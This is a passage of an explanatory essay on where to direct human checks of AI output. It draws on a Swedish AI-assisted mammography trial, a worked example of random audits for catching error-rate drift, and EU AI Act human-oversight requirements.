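The group with two readers contained only 7% of the women but 85% of the cancers found. If a second radiologist finds one extra cancer for every ten already found, each extra cancer takes about 140 extra readings among women with a score of 10, and about 50,000 among those with scores of 1 to 7. Even if the second reader were several times better at catching missed cancers among the low scores, reading the high scores would still be a far better use of time.

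The AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings in the interim results. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a 44.2% reduction in the full trial. The two groups were nearly the same size, and radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other.

Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the patient, so finding more isn't necessarily an improvement. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, therefore also counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result, up to the next screening or for two years. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. After a clear result, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI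 and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the reduced reading did much harm.

This is strong evidence that people can safely give less attention to some cases if a measured score identifies them. But the trial doesn't show that the score is a better guide than radiologists' judgments of difficulty, because neither group used those judgments to assign second readers. The score also measures cancer risk rather than difficulty, so a large, obvious tumour would get a 10 despite being easy to see. Human judgments of difficulty still had a role in both groups, since radiologists could refer doubtful cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

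The improvement in detection probably came from the program's scores and marks helping the remaining radiologists, not from moving the second readers. Lång and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which adding a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than a single reader alone. Removing the second reader from 92% of examinations should therefore have reduced detection, but it rose by 1.4 per 1,000.

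Having one radiologist read the low-scoring examinations took many hours for each cancer found. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour. At that rate, reading the examinations with scores of 1 to 7 took roughly 600 hours and found six cancers, or one per 100 hours. Those with a score of 10 took about half an hour per cancer, even with two readers. A health service short of radiologists will be tempted to drop the low-score readings, which made up about two thirds of the reading left in the AI group. It would then miss the six cancers, which were 2.5% of those found, close to the 2.7% in the Norwegian data. It would also lose the only person who could notice if the program started to fail.

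The person checking the machine's work isn't fully independent of it, though. A radiologist who has just seen a low score, such as 2, expects a normal image. Lång and colleagues used this effect deliberately because they expected it to reduce false alarms among low-scoring images and missed cancers among high-scoring ones. They found no sign of harm but warned that radiologists could come to rely too much on the program over time.

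Other researchers have avoided this by adding AI to the usual two readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier trial in which two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Cases with a high AI score then went to discussion, even if neither radiologist had suspected anything. This protects against confident misses by both the machine and people, but it gives up most of the saving in labour.

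### Random checks of easy cases

A firm that checks only the cases where it predicts a high error rate will have no new evidence about the others. Even if its predictions were right at first, they can become wrong as software and customers change. Waymo's cars stopped correctly for school buses until an update to another part of the software, and a firm that no longer checked that behavior would have been slow to notice the change.

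The remedy is to check some of the easy cases at random. These checks usually correct few errors, so the value-of-a-check rule would rank them last. They are useful mainly because they provide information about all the cases that nobody checked.

Suppose a firm's AI system handles 10,000 routine cases a month with an error rate of 0.5%, and an update raises the rate to 3%, adding 250 errors a month. The firm checks 100 of the month's cases at random, and its checkers catch 90% of the errors in that sample. It investigates whenever they find at least two errors in a month.

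| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per month | 50 | 300 |
| Chance that the checkers find at least one | 36% | 94% |
| Chance that they find at least two | 8% | 76% |

If the firm checked 1% of its routine work, it would have about a 76% chance of noticing the problem within a month, and it would investigate a false alarm about once a year. Checking the 100 cases that look hardest might reveal nothing, because the update could have affected only the simple ones.

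Random checks work much less well for very rare errors. In the Swedish trial, a random 1% of the examinations scored 1 to 7 would have been about 305 mammograms, with only a 6% chance of including any of the six cancers. A screening programme has to follow patients over time instead, as Gommers and colleagues did when they counted later cancers. An office might use customer complaints, refunds or corrections, though these miss errors that customers don't notice.

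The checks also count only the errors that people catch. If checkers catch 40% of errors, a true error rate of 5% will look like 2%. A firm can estimate the catch rate by planting known mistakes among ordinary cases and counting how many its staff find. Doing this for both easy and hard work would give the firm measurements of two of the three numbers in the rule, so it would no longer need to guess them from how difficult the work looks.

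### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026, a provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

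Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. These criteria concern stakes more than difficulty, but they apply to the system as a whole and don't specify which outputs an organisation should check. An employer using AI to sort job applications could check the borderline candidates, the rejected ones or a random sample.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. The requirement applies to obvious matches as well as doubtful ones, so it also covers those the machine gets wrong with high confidence.

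Under *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk systems must monitor them and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They can decide how to use their own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures the provider specifies. The provider usually has the best data on where its system fails, and could use those measures to direct attention to particular kinds of case.

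These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, they take effect in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests regulators could use, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. The choice matters because a checklist can confirm that a trained person has the power to overrule the system, but not that the person looks for errors in the right places. Testing that would take an experiment, such as one that includes known errors among both easy and hard cases.
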